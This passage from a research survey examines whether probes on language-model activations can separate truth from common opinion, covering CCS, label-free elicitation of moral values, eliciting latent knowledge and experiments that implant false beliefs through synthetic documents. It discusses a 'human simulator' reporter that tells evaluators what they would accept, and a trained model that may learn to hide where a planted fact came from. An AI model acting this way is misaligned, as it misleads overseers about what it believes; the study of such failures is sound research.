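These shifts don't all count against a stable moral view. Many people think we have special duties to our families, so replacing strangers with relatives may change what is right. A shift caused by mentioning "terrified screams" is harder to defend when the number of victims and what happens to them stay the same. So is a shift caused by spelling out a benefit that the original already implied, although a reader might have missed it. A probe's designer could use these differences to check whether a moral score is responding to tone, which is likely if it moves as much for a vivid adjective as for a morally relevant fact.

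People's verdicts also shifted in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The largest shift came from making the victims relatives (12 points) and the smallest from spelling out the consequences (8 points), whereas most of the models responded most to consequences. Agreement on the original dilemmas didn't predict agreement on the shifts. GPT-4o-mini matched the survey's verdict on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes, an older model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts correlated better with people's when the dilemmas spelled out the consequences (0.52 against 0.40). The findings about models concern their choices, and a probe on their activations might be more or less steady.

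For a relativist, it also matters which moral standard the model is applying. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral cases in four steps. Another model divided 100 points at each step among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. Probes on two of the models could partly predict this division from the activations. The leading theory changed in 55 to 58% of transitions from one step to the next, and stayed the same throughout in only about one case in six. If a model has no fixed standard, a score relative to "the model's standard" has no clear meaning. However, the leading theory typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a fairly small change could replace it, and the models may have been using the same mixture of considerations throughout.

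### Moral judgements without human labels

If labels carry common opinion into a probe, one remedy is to do without them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried this with internal coherence maximization, which uses a model's output probabilities rather than a probe on its activations. The algorithm starts with random true-or-false labels for a few moral claims and repeatedly proposes new or changed labels. It mostly accepts a change if the whole set scores better on two counts: the model can predict each label more confidently from the others, and no labels contradict each other (for instance, by marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true).

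On ETHICS, this did much better than just asking the same model, except on the part about well-being. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the human ones.

| Model | Commonsense, asked directly | Commonsense, label-free method | Well-being, asked directly | Well-being, label-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 86 | 52 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 | 49 | 60 |

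Alizadeh and colleagues also got at least 81% on a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. They conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities that this method can bring out.

The method used no human labels to find its answers, but its accuracy score measures how often those answers agree with human labels. Norm Bank is explicitly a description of what participants thought, and part of it comes from the commonsense section of ETHICS, so the two tests aren't fully independent. A model that had learned what most people would say, and labelled every claim that way, would do extremely well on both. Its labels would also be easy to predict from one another, which is what the method looks for. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the models have a coherent idea of common moral opinion, but it doesn't show whether they have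 any other moral view.

The method did worst on the well-being part of ETHICS, which Alizadeh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reasoning about outcomes. But this part asks which of two experiences a typical person would find more pleasant, such as a game of hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle or one that tires him out before his nap. That is closer to a psychological prediction than to a judgement of right and wrong, so the existence of a fact is less in dispute here than in the rest of ETHICS.

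A third test used statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, applied to 213 groups of people. The method's answers counted as biased in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for the pretrained models when asked directly and 9.9% for the chat versions. The target here is a moral ideal rather than a poll, but many of the statements are worded as descriptions of the world as it is. One says that a group has the right to leave any country, including its own, and the groups include people from North Korea. This may be true as a claim about moral rights, but it is false as a claim about what North Korean law allows in practice, so a truth feature that correctly reported the legal facts would lose points on this test. Models made fewer errors when the statement said that people "should have" a right. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned human aspirations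 against bias, but another explanation is that "should" removes the ambiguity.

Label-free methods can also pick up a distinction other than the moral one. Canavan and colleagues applied several of them to political statements from a fact-checking website that had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, most of the methods' answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Moral claims are often associated with a political side too, so a coherent set of moral labels might partly reflect political leaning.

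Such methods are also about as confident on contested political claims as on school mathematics. Canavan and colleagues tested them on an equal mix of the two and measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A method with extreme scores on mathematics and middling scores on politics would get close to 100%, and one equally confident on both would get 50%. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematical answers well. For comparison, the researchers trained a probe with labels, using 0.5 as the target for every political claim.

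A probe trained like that might learn only to recognise politics as a topic, and Canavan and colleagues note that some methods did tell the two sources apart. The contested scenarios that Hendrycks and colleagues collected would allow a fairer test, because they come from the same forum as many of the clear ones and differ mainly in how evenly people split over them. An expressivist or an error theorist would still want the same output for clear and contested scenarios. A realist would want less confidence on the contested ones, but only to the extent that disagreement is evidence that the question is hard.

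## Do settled questions and consistency fix the answer on unsettled ones?

The difficulty of telling moral truth from common opinion also arises outside morality. Suppose two features agree on every settled statement but disagree on some unsettled ones. Any label on a settled statement fits both features equally well or equally badly. If we thought one feature was three times as likely as the other to be right before collecting such labels, we should still think so after collecting a million. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

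### Two directions with the same record

In a hypothetical model with only two activations per statement, every settled true statement lies at (1, 0) and every settled false one at (−1, 0). The table shows the score w · h, before applying σ, for two probes with different weights. A positive score means "true".

| Statement | Activations | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and true | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
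| Settled and false | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| A moral claim | (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Both probes are perfect on the settled statements, where even their covariance-weighted similarity is exactly 1. They give opposite verdicts on the moral claim.

Training on the labels can't distinguish between them. Logistic regression adjusts each weight in proportion to the matching activation, and the second activation is 0 for every settled statement, so the second weight keeps its initial value. Researchers often add a penalty for large weights, which would shrink the second weight to 0 and classify the moral claim as false. The penalty is sensible practice, but it favors small weights without drawing on any evidence about morality.

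More varied labels can rule out some probes. A settled true statement with activations (0.5, −1) would score 0.5 with the weights (1, 0) and −0.5 with (1, 1), which rules out the second probe. But the second activation might represent something that only moral claims have, such as blame, and then no settled statement would test the probe's weight on it.

CCS does choose between these two probes, but for a bad reason. Suppose that negating a statement reverses the sign of its activations, so the denial of the moral claim lies at (0.2, −1). Both probes then satisfy the consistency condition perfectly, since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z. The min term adds 0.20 to the loss for the weights (1, 0), which give the claim 0.45 and its denial 0.55, but only 0.10 for (1, 1), which give them 0.69 and 0.31. CCS favours (1, 1) because the moral claim lies further from that probe's boundary.

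### Four candidates and five statements

Real candidates have meanings as well as positions. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that Ann's coin would have landed heads and 0.3 that breaking a promise for convenience is wrong. We ask it to play a gambler who thinks every coin lands heads and only fools keep promises. "Common opinion" here means what most people would say about the sentence without any lead-in.

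| Statement | Settled? | Own view | Common opinion | Truth in context | The gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | true | true | true | true |
| If Ann had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads. | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | disputed | true |
| (Suppose that Paris is in Italy.) The Eiffel Tower is in Italy. | yes | false | false | true | true |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. | yes | false | true | true | true |
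| It is wrong to break a promise for convenience. | no | 0.3 | true | disputed | false |

All four candidates give the same answer on the Paris sentence. On the Eiffel Tower sentence, the model's own view and common opinion differ from the other two, and on the Frodo sentence, the model's own view differs from all the rest. A designer who has decided that the labels should describe the real world will label both of these sentences "false", and only the model's own view fits both labels.

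That solution works only because the table has so few columns. A fifth candidate is what most people believe about the real world. Most people know that Frodo never existed, so this candidate matches the model's own view in the first four rows and differs only on the promise, which has no label. We could exclude it with a popular misconception that the model doesn't share, such as the belief that an octopus has one heart. That test wouldn't exclude expert opinion, for which we would need a question that experts get wrong and somebody can check.

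One candidate that passes every test of this kind is what careful people would conclude after checking everything they can. It matches every correct label as long as their checks are sound.

The same difficulty arises in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the problem's two main kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

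Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Its developers can reward correct answers about temperature, rainfall and wind because the reports include those measurements. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining, even if the system can make a good guess from the other readings. An honest system and one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true can both earn full reward. Under the theorem, training that uses feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct.

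This doesn't mean that training will produce a dishonest system. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, such as probes. But a probe trained only on labels depends, in much the same way, on what people can check.

Better instruments can let people check things they couldn't check before. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope. Friedl and colleagues cite Neptune as a hidden variable that someone later observed, but they doubt that we will ever be able to observe every fact of interest. Ann's coin and the promise are harder cases than Neptune because it is unclear what an instrument could measure.

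### Are there only a few candidates?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, gave an optimistic answer in 2022. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, features that look like the model's knowledge will be few, so researchers can list them and identify the right one. In more detail, the argument is:

1. A model consistently represents only a few features that behave like truth, such as what it believes and what a human would say.
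2. A method like CCS can find them one at a time, by looking for another consistent feature that doesn't correlate with those already found.
3. One of them is the model's own view.
4. A handful of checks will then pick it out. Ten yes-or-no checks are enough to separate 1,024 candidates.

Step 3 is plausible for a capable model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that we should take seriously the hypothesis that models represent whether some sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful. For step 4, Burns suggested a check that needs no labels. On questions too hard for any human, a feature for what humans would say should be near 0.5, while a very capable model's own view should be confident.

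Farquhar and colleagues object to step 1. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each of these could be a separate, consistent candidate. They also cite work by Fabien Roger, who built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy.

How many such features models have is an open question, but step 4 fails for some unsettled statements even if there are only two. Separating two candidates takes one yes-or-no check, and no label can provide it if they agree on every settled statement. Burns's test with hard questions doesn't provide it either in the cases that matter here. A sensible model's own view of Ann's coin is 0.5, the same as everyone else's. On the promise, most people are already confident. A feature for what a brilliant utilitarian would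 say might also be confident on every hard question, and so pass the test as easily as the model's own view.

### Why the CCS loss can't choose

Two works from 2023 argued that the consistency condition in CCS can't single out truth.

Farquhar and colleagues proved it by constructing rivals. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe that scores the "Yes" half of each contrast pair h and the "No" half 1 − h. "Is Paris in France?" has 15 letters, so the scores are 0 and 1, and the loss is

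(1 − 0 − 1)² + min(0, 1)² = 0.

This is the lowest possible loss. The probe's final answer is the average of 0 and 1 − 1, which is 0, so it labels "Paris is in France" as false because of the number of letters.

Their second theorem starts from any existing probe. If we replace both scores for a question with one minus the score, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, the answer reverses but the sum still misses 1 by the same amount. In the corrected version of the loss, which treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, the other term doesn't change either. We can therefore keep the probe's answers on every settled statement and reverse them on any of the unsettled ones. Ten unsettled moral claims have 1,024 possible sets of verdicts, and for each set there is a probe with the same loss and the same accuracy on the settled statements.

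The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions but, as Farquhar and colleagues say, not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. A linear probe probably can't count letters in most models. So the theorems refute the claim that the loss itself singles out truth, but CCS could still find truth for some other reason, such as truth being the most prominent feature.

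Their experiments make that less likely. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. This reduced the accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods to chance on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Many CCS runs sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a subtler test, the examples in the prompt showed a character called Alice who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Both changes had less effect on a model trained to follow instructions.

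Even these results have rival explanations. Farquhar and colleagues themselves point out that when a probe appears to follow Alice's stated opinion of a review, it might only be detecting whether her word (such as "positive") matches the word at the end of the prompt.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They first explain that labels are insufficient because a designer can only label statements whose truth is clear, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and the claim that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour will increase unemployment. On the statements that can be labeled, truth coincides with properties like "true and easy to verify online" and "true or believed by most Westerners". Adding the disputed statements wouldn't solve this, because if some were labeled wrongly,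 a probe for common belief could match the labels better than a probe for truth.

They then tested CCS on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The worst possible score is 50%, because researchers pick the better of the two readings. At the last layer, a small neural-network probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, because it had learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average activations should have prevented this, and a better correction might. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that linear probes did no better, at 53% to 56%.

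Levinstein and Herrmann don't expect a better correction to solve the underlying problem. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

Let P(x) mean that most people believe x. If a claim has a 0.4 chance of being both true and believed by most people, the second term is 0.6, and the pair passes the consistency test just as truth would.

However, the formula in this example uses "and" for one half of the pair and "or" for the other. A feature that applied the same test to both halves would fail on unpopular truths. "An octopus has three hearts" is true but not commonly believed, and its negation may be commonly believed but is false. If the test were "and" for both, each would score 0, giving a loss of 1. To pass, the feature has to treat negated sentences differently from affirmative ones. The LLaMA result shows that probes can recognise negated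 sentences, so the rival is still possible, but it is more contrived than the formula suggests.

### What has followed since 2023

Later work mostly supports these criticisms. Schouten and Bloem accept that probabilities should sum to one for any yes-or-no variable, not just truth, and treat CCS as a general method for finding such variables.

Other label-free methods have become more accurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared CCS with internal coherence maximization, which Alizadeh and colleagues later applied to moral claims. CCS had the benefit of its best layer and the better of its two readings.

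| Test | CCS | Internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Judging the better of two answers (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The middle row is the most relevant because a feature that followed popular opinion should do badly on questions about popular misconceptions. The score of 90.9% is good evidence against popular opinion but no evidence against expert opinion, which would score at least as well. The last row is less relevant because it measures human preferences rather than facts.

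In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried something close to Burns's proposal. They combined several label-free predictors, hoping that at least one had found the right concept, and separately combined label-free training with labels from easier tasks. Both approaches sometimes did better than the standard methods, but neither was reliable.

### Do stricter consistency conditions help?

CCS checks only one rule of probability. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the CCS loss to check many rules at once, across any number of related statements, each with several phrasings. It measures how far a probe's scores are from the nearest set of coherent probabilities.

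Requiring consistency quickly rules out the silly candidates. A feature that marks statements as true when they have an even number of letters would mark two such statements as true but their combination as false, because joining them with "and" adds three letters. A feature that gives high scores to statements without the word "not" would give high scores to both "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Ann", which can't both be true.

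Stricter conditions can even eliminate one version of common opinion. Suppose three people consider the argument about promises and little brothers. Each of them is consistent:

| | Breaking the promise is wrong | If that is wrong, so is getting your brother to do it | Getting your brother to do it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
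| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Share who say yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The majority accepts both premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A feature that reported the majority's verdict on each sentence would be logically inconsistent here, although it would pass the CCS test on each sentence and its negation.

But if everyone is consistent, the feature in the bottom row, which reports how popular each claim is, will pass every test of probabilistic consistency, however many statements we include. This is because the share of people who accept a statement is the chance that a person picked at random accepts it, so it behaves like a probability. Only the min term in CCS would penalise the feature's middling scores, and it also penalises middling scores that reflect real uncertainty.

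Farquhar and colleagues speculate that new consistency conditions would remove distractions like "Banana", but that a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, which will be consistent too.

### Two consistent moral codes

Two moral codes show how much freedom consistency leaves. Under the outcome code, an act is wrong if and only if another available act would have left people better off overall. Under the promise code, an act is wrong if and only if it breaks a promise or harms someone.

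| Claim | Outcome code | Promise code |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to mock a crying child. | true | true |
| It is wrong to stay in bed after promising to drive a friend to hospital. | true | true |
| It is wrong to break a promise to a dead friend when everyone alive would be better off. | false | true |
| It is wrong to spend money on a holiday when it could have saved a stranger's life. | true | false |

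Given the facts about an act, each code implies either that it is wrong or that it isn't, never both. We can then work out in the ordinary way the truth value of any sentence built from these claims with "not", "and" or "or". A probe whose outputs matched either code would have a CCS loss of zero and also pass the stricter tests.

Labels on clear cases don't help choose between the codes either, since both give the usual verdict on the first two claims. If some ETHICS annotators judged by the outcome code and others by the promise code, the filter for strong agreement would have removed many of the cases that could distinguish the two.

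A moral realist might reply that a code must be free of contradiction and also fit our considered judgements about particular cases, and that perhaps only one code would do both in the end. That may be true, but those judgements would then serve as labels, and they come from people. A feature that tracked what people would judge after long reflection would fit them perfectly, whether or not the people were right. Someone who thinks moral truth just is what people would agree on after reflection can accept this feature, but most realists can't.

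Political views raise the same problem. Each normative claim that Canavan and colleagues used is typical of either liberals or conservatives. Marking all the liberal claims true and all the conservative ones false could be consistent, and so could the reverse.

### What consistency can still do

Consistency works best as a filter. A feature whose outputs on related statements are badly inconsistent is not a good guide to truth, and researchers can discover this without knowing whether any of the statements is true. Consistency also narrows the possibilities on unsettled questions. There are eight ways to mark the three sentences about promises and brothers true or false, but only four are consistent if we treat the "if" sentence as a material conditional. Someone who learned that one of the sentences was true could draw conclusions about the others.

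There are also some sentences that no feature can score correctly. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski. The sentence "The truth probe will score this sentence as false" is true if the probe scores it as false, and false if the probe scores it as true. The sentence is settled in a sense, because anyone can run the probe and read the score, yet either score is wrong. Allowing a score of 0.5 helps with "This sentence is not true", because 0.5 is the only number equal to one minus itself. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" brings the paradox back. Jansma trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B that got 94% of ordinary test sentences right and gave erratic scores to sentences like these. The argument rules out a perfect truth probe for any language that can describe the probe. It has little bearing on Ann's coin or the promise, since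 neither sentence mentions a probe, and Jansma stresses that truth probes can still be useful.

A more practical risk is that the filter removes the feature we want. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* suggests that a model's beliefs, if it has any, come from a bundle of rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. People who sincerely believe most of what they say also contradict themselves occasionally. An ideology that appears in thousands of tidy essays in the training data may be more consistent than the model's own view. A researcher who always keeps the most consistent candidate could end up with the ideology, and to notice the mistake would need to check which feature the model relies on when it acts.

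## What evidence could decide when no outcome will ever come in?

We can get evidence without waiting for an outcome by looking at which feature a model relies on when it acts. There are several other ways, but each helps with only some of the statements that labels don't settle. Counterfactuals about repeatable events are the easiest to get evidence on.

### Counterfactuals that we can run

We can check a counterfactual about a saved chess game by changing one move and letting the same program reply, though nobody can go back and toss Ann's coin. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses short computer programs to test language models on counterfactuals that can be rerun in this way. One program draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8 and takes an input x. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is more than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5,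 and r × x otherwise.

Suppose the program ran with x = 3 and returned 4. What would it have returned if x had been 20? Pearl's three steps give the answer:

1. Infer the background. Since r − 3 = 4, r was 7.
2. Change x to 20 and keep r at 7.
3. Recompute. 20 is more than 15 and 7 is not below 5, so the program returns 7 × 20 = 140.

We can then run the program with r = 7 and x = 20 and see whether it returns 140. Vashishtha and colleagues compared this task with an easier one in which the model is given r. Accuracy fell by 25 to 40% when models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had to work out r. Those models are well over a year old, so current ones may do much better.

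The study tested the models' answers, but the same programs could test a truth feature. Researchers would choose the feature using plain facts, then compare its scores for "If x had been 20, the program would have returned 140" and for the same sentence with 27 in place of 140, the result of mistakenly adding. The test is fair only where the model can give the right answer when asked.

Vashishtha and colleagues also made programs that return only a remainder, so several values of r fit the model's input. If our program returned the remainder after division by 3, and gave 1 when x was 3, then r could be 4 or 7. With x = 20, it would have returned 0 for one of those values and 2 for the other. They count an answer as fully correct only if it lists both possibilities. A truth feature should presumably give each possibility a score of about 0.5. But the experimenter can still look up r, so this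 is like a coin that someone has tossed and hidden.

Ann's coin is more like a machine that draws a random number from physical noise only when someone presses a key. If nobody presses the key, there is no number to look up, and a later press draws a new one. A thousand later presses would show whether the chance of heads is 0.5, but not what the machine would have produced if someone had pressed the key earlier.

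*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* notes that a language model starts every new conversation from the same state. Researchers can therefore check a counterfactual such as "If the question had mentioned Bob, the model would have answered no" by changing one word and running the model again, as long as they switch off the randomness in how it picks its words. This would give them a large supply of counterfactuals in ordinary English with known answers.

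Success on these tests would show that a feature can handle more than plain facts. It would be weaker evidence that the feature correctly handles statements like "If the treaty had failed, there would have been a war", because a program's code specifies what to hold fixed, and we have no such specification for history. The tests also can't distinguish between two candidate features that differ only on counterfactuals we can't run.

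### What a randomised trial can settle

Doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment, but they can compare groups. Suppose they randomly assign a large number of patients to treatment or no treatment, and 60% recover with it and 40% without it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so these percentages are good estimates of the recovery rates if all the patients took the treatment and if none did. From the difference of 20 percentage points, doctors can settle whether more of the whole group would recover with the treatment than without it.

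It doesn't settle how many patients recover only because of the treatment. Suppose, as the Rubin causal model does, that each patient has a definite outcome with the treatment and a definite outcome without it. There are then four kinds of patient. Let a be the share who recover either way, b the share who recover only with the treatment, c the share who recover only without it, and d the share who don't recover either way. The trial gives us

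a + b = 0.6 and a + c = 0.4.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 0.2 + c. Since c can't be negative, b is at least 0.2. And since a can't be negative, the first equation means that b is at most 0.6. Both limits are possible:

| | Recover either way | Only with treatment | Only without treatment | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest helped | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Most helped | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

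The treatment harms nobody in the top row and 40% of patients in the bottom row, but the trial results are the same in both, so a larger trial wouldn't help to distinguish them.

Carla had the treatment and recovered, and a feature scores the statement "If Carla had not had the treatment, she would not have recovered." Among patients like her, the share for whom this is true is b / 0.6, which lies between one third and 1. An average score of 0.2 over many such patients is therefore too low, but averages of 0.5 and 0.9 are both compatible with the trial. The trial also can't show whether Carla's own score is right.

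More information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups. In the first, everyone recovers with the treatment and 20% recover without it. In the second, 20% recover with it and 60% without it. The overall recovery rates are still 60% with the treatment and 40% without it. Exactly 80% of the first group would recover only if treated, as would between 0% and 20% of the second, so b now lies between 40% and 50% overall.

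These limits assume that each patient would have had one definite outcome without treatment. If recovery without treatment is a matter of chance, then on Lewis's account "would not have recovered without treatment" may be false of every treated patient, and the share helped, in this strict sense, could be zero. A feature that outputs chances avoids this problem. If every patient has a 40% chance of recovering without treatment, regardless of how they would do with treatment, the feature should score the sentence about Carla at 0.6, which is within the range.

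Trials can catch some errors in counterfactuals about medicine or policy, but only on average. They don't help with fiction, and they can show what a policy does without showing whether it is right.

### Planting the answer in advance

Researchers can also train a model to have a known belief, or to make known mistakes, and then compare a probe's output with what they trained into the model.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight small models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 21 + 32 = 63 true and 21 + 32 = 53 false.

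Mallen and colleagues trained probes on questions that mention Alice, where the correct answer is also the model's answer, and tested them on questions that mention Bob, where the two often differ. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's errors and 0.87 for correct labels. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when trained as its inventors intended, on all the questions together.

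This was good evidence that a probe can do more than repeat a model's output. But the models probably didn't believe Bob's sums. Light training had changed their answers to prompts containing one name, but probably not their knowledge of arithmetic. The probes could therefore have been tracking either the models' own views or the truth. Distinguishing the two requires a model that believes something false.

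Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to bring this about. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as an invented detail about a recent event, and some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They compared three methods:

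- **Prompting:** telling the model the claim in the most convincing prompt out of 20.
- **Editing:** changing the parts of the network that seem to store the fact.
- **Synthetic documents:** training the model on 40,000 computer-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They then checked whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also put the model under pressure. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

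Editing worked badly throughout. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both made the model use the claim in other tasks. Under pressure, the prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was absurd.

Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Except on the absurd claims, the probe usually scored the planted claim as true and the correct alternative as false for both methods. So the probe did not distinguish claims the model would drop when challenged from claims it would defend. Stalnaker drew a similar distinction between accepting a claim and believing it. A high score on a truth probe is therefore not enough to show belief.

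In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 topics that they hadn't planted, and trained probes to separate true from false on all but one of the 60 topics. On the remaining topic, the probes usually classified a planted falsehood as false. They missed every planted claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. One of these probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that a model may represent some planted claims somewhat like suppositions. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't show disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text.

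The method could be extended to counterfactuals. A model that really believes cakes need 450°F should also accept "If Ann had baked her cake at 350°F, it would have been underdone". A feature that tracks the model's own view should score this sentence high, and one that tracks expert opinion should score it low. For a moral claim, researchers could write documents that present the claim as correct but rejected by most people. Training on these documents should change the model's own view but not its estimate of common opinion. Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test normative beliefs.

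A single model that believes whatever the experimenter writes in the prompt would avoid the need to train a separate model for each false fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered simple questions as if the new fact were its own knowledge, without mentioning the tag, in 86% of cases, compared with 9% for the original model. Its answers held up less well when challenged than those of models trained on documents about a single fact.

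Their work also shows two risks. First, they rewarded one version of the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, and they point out that it may simply have learned to hide where the fact came from. So they looked for words like "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations. These appeared when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but hardly at all after training. Second, training on documents about one false fact blurred the model's distinction between real things and invented ones, such as Hogwarts, although the new method mostly preserved it. A model could therefore fail a test on fiction because of its planted beliefs.

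Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that a feature finds beliefs researchers put into the model on purpose. A model might represent the views it picks up from ordinary text in a different way. The answer key also lists what the model was taught, which for a moral claim may or may not be true.

### Four standards for a belief

If there is no answer key, we can ask whether the feature behaves like a belief in other ways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, proposes four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A feature can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

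Accuracy means being right on questions where we know the answer and the model should know it too. For counterfactuals, the test could use programs and everyday cases like the dry match. What accuracy means for fiction is less clear. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, explain that a belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as being the head chef of a French restaurant. A high score for "Frodo carried the One Ring" might therefore be a good record of an imagined world but a bad belief about ours. Adding Lewis's prefix "In the story" to the sentence avoids this problem.

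Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because its internal states are supposed to match the text, whether or not the text is true. Training that rewards truthful answers could change this. If they are right, such training would work less well for moral claims than for geography, because raters can check whether a city is in France and reward the true answer, but on a moral question they can only reward the answer they agree with.

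One kind of accuracy test works even when nobody knows the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest including claims that a model couldn't reasonably be sure of, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. The claim that Ann's coin would have landed heads is another example. We can tell that a feature is wrong to give this claim a score of 0.95 without knowing how the coin would have landed.

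Coherence tests compare a feature's scores across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences. For counterfactuals, the tests should require only what every account accepts. "If Ann had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads and rolled off the table" should never score above the same sentence without "and rolled off the table". For fiction, a feature that gives high scores to both "Frodo carried the One Ring" and "Frodo never existed" is switching between the story and the real world. For moral claims, "It is wrong to break this promise" and "Breaking this promise is wrong" should get the same score. Many moral views would pass such tests, as the outcome code and the promise code do.

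Uniformity means that the same way of reading the activations works across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein allow the direction and layer to vary, as long as researchers can predict where to look. Uniformity is the standard that would let us extend a feature from settled statements to unsettled ones. If a probe trained on cities also works on fiction, on counterfactuals about programs and on the averages from trials, we have more reason to trust it on counterfactuals about history. We can't extend it to moral claims through similar steps, because the labels at every step would be opinions.

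Use is the most promising standard for unsettled statements because it doesn't need labels. A feature meets this standard if the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If researchers push that representation towards "false" and the model recommends the newspaper instead, the model was probably using the representation as a belief.

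We could do the same with "If the driver had braked, she would have stopped in time". Lowering the feature's value should make the model less likely to blame the driver. For fiction, the score for "Frodo carried the One Ring" should affect how the model continues the story but not whether it lists Frodo among historical figures. For the promise sentence, the score should affect the advice the model gives to someone considering breaking a promise.

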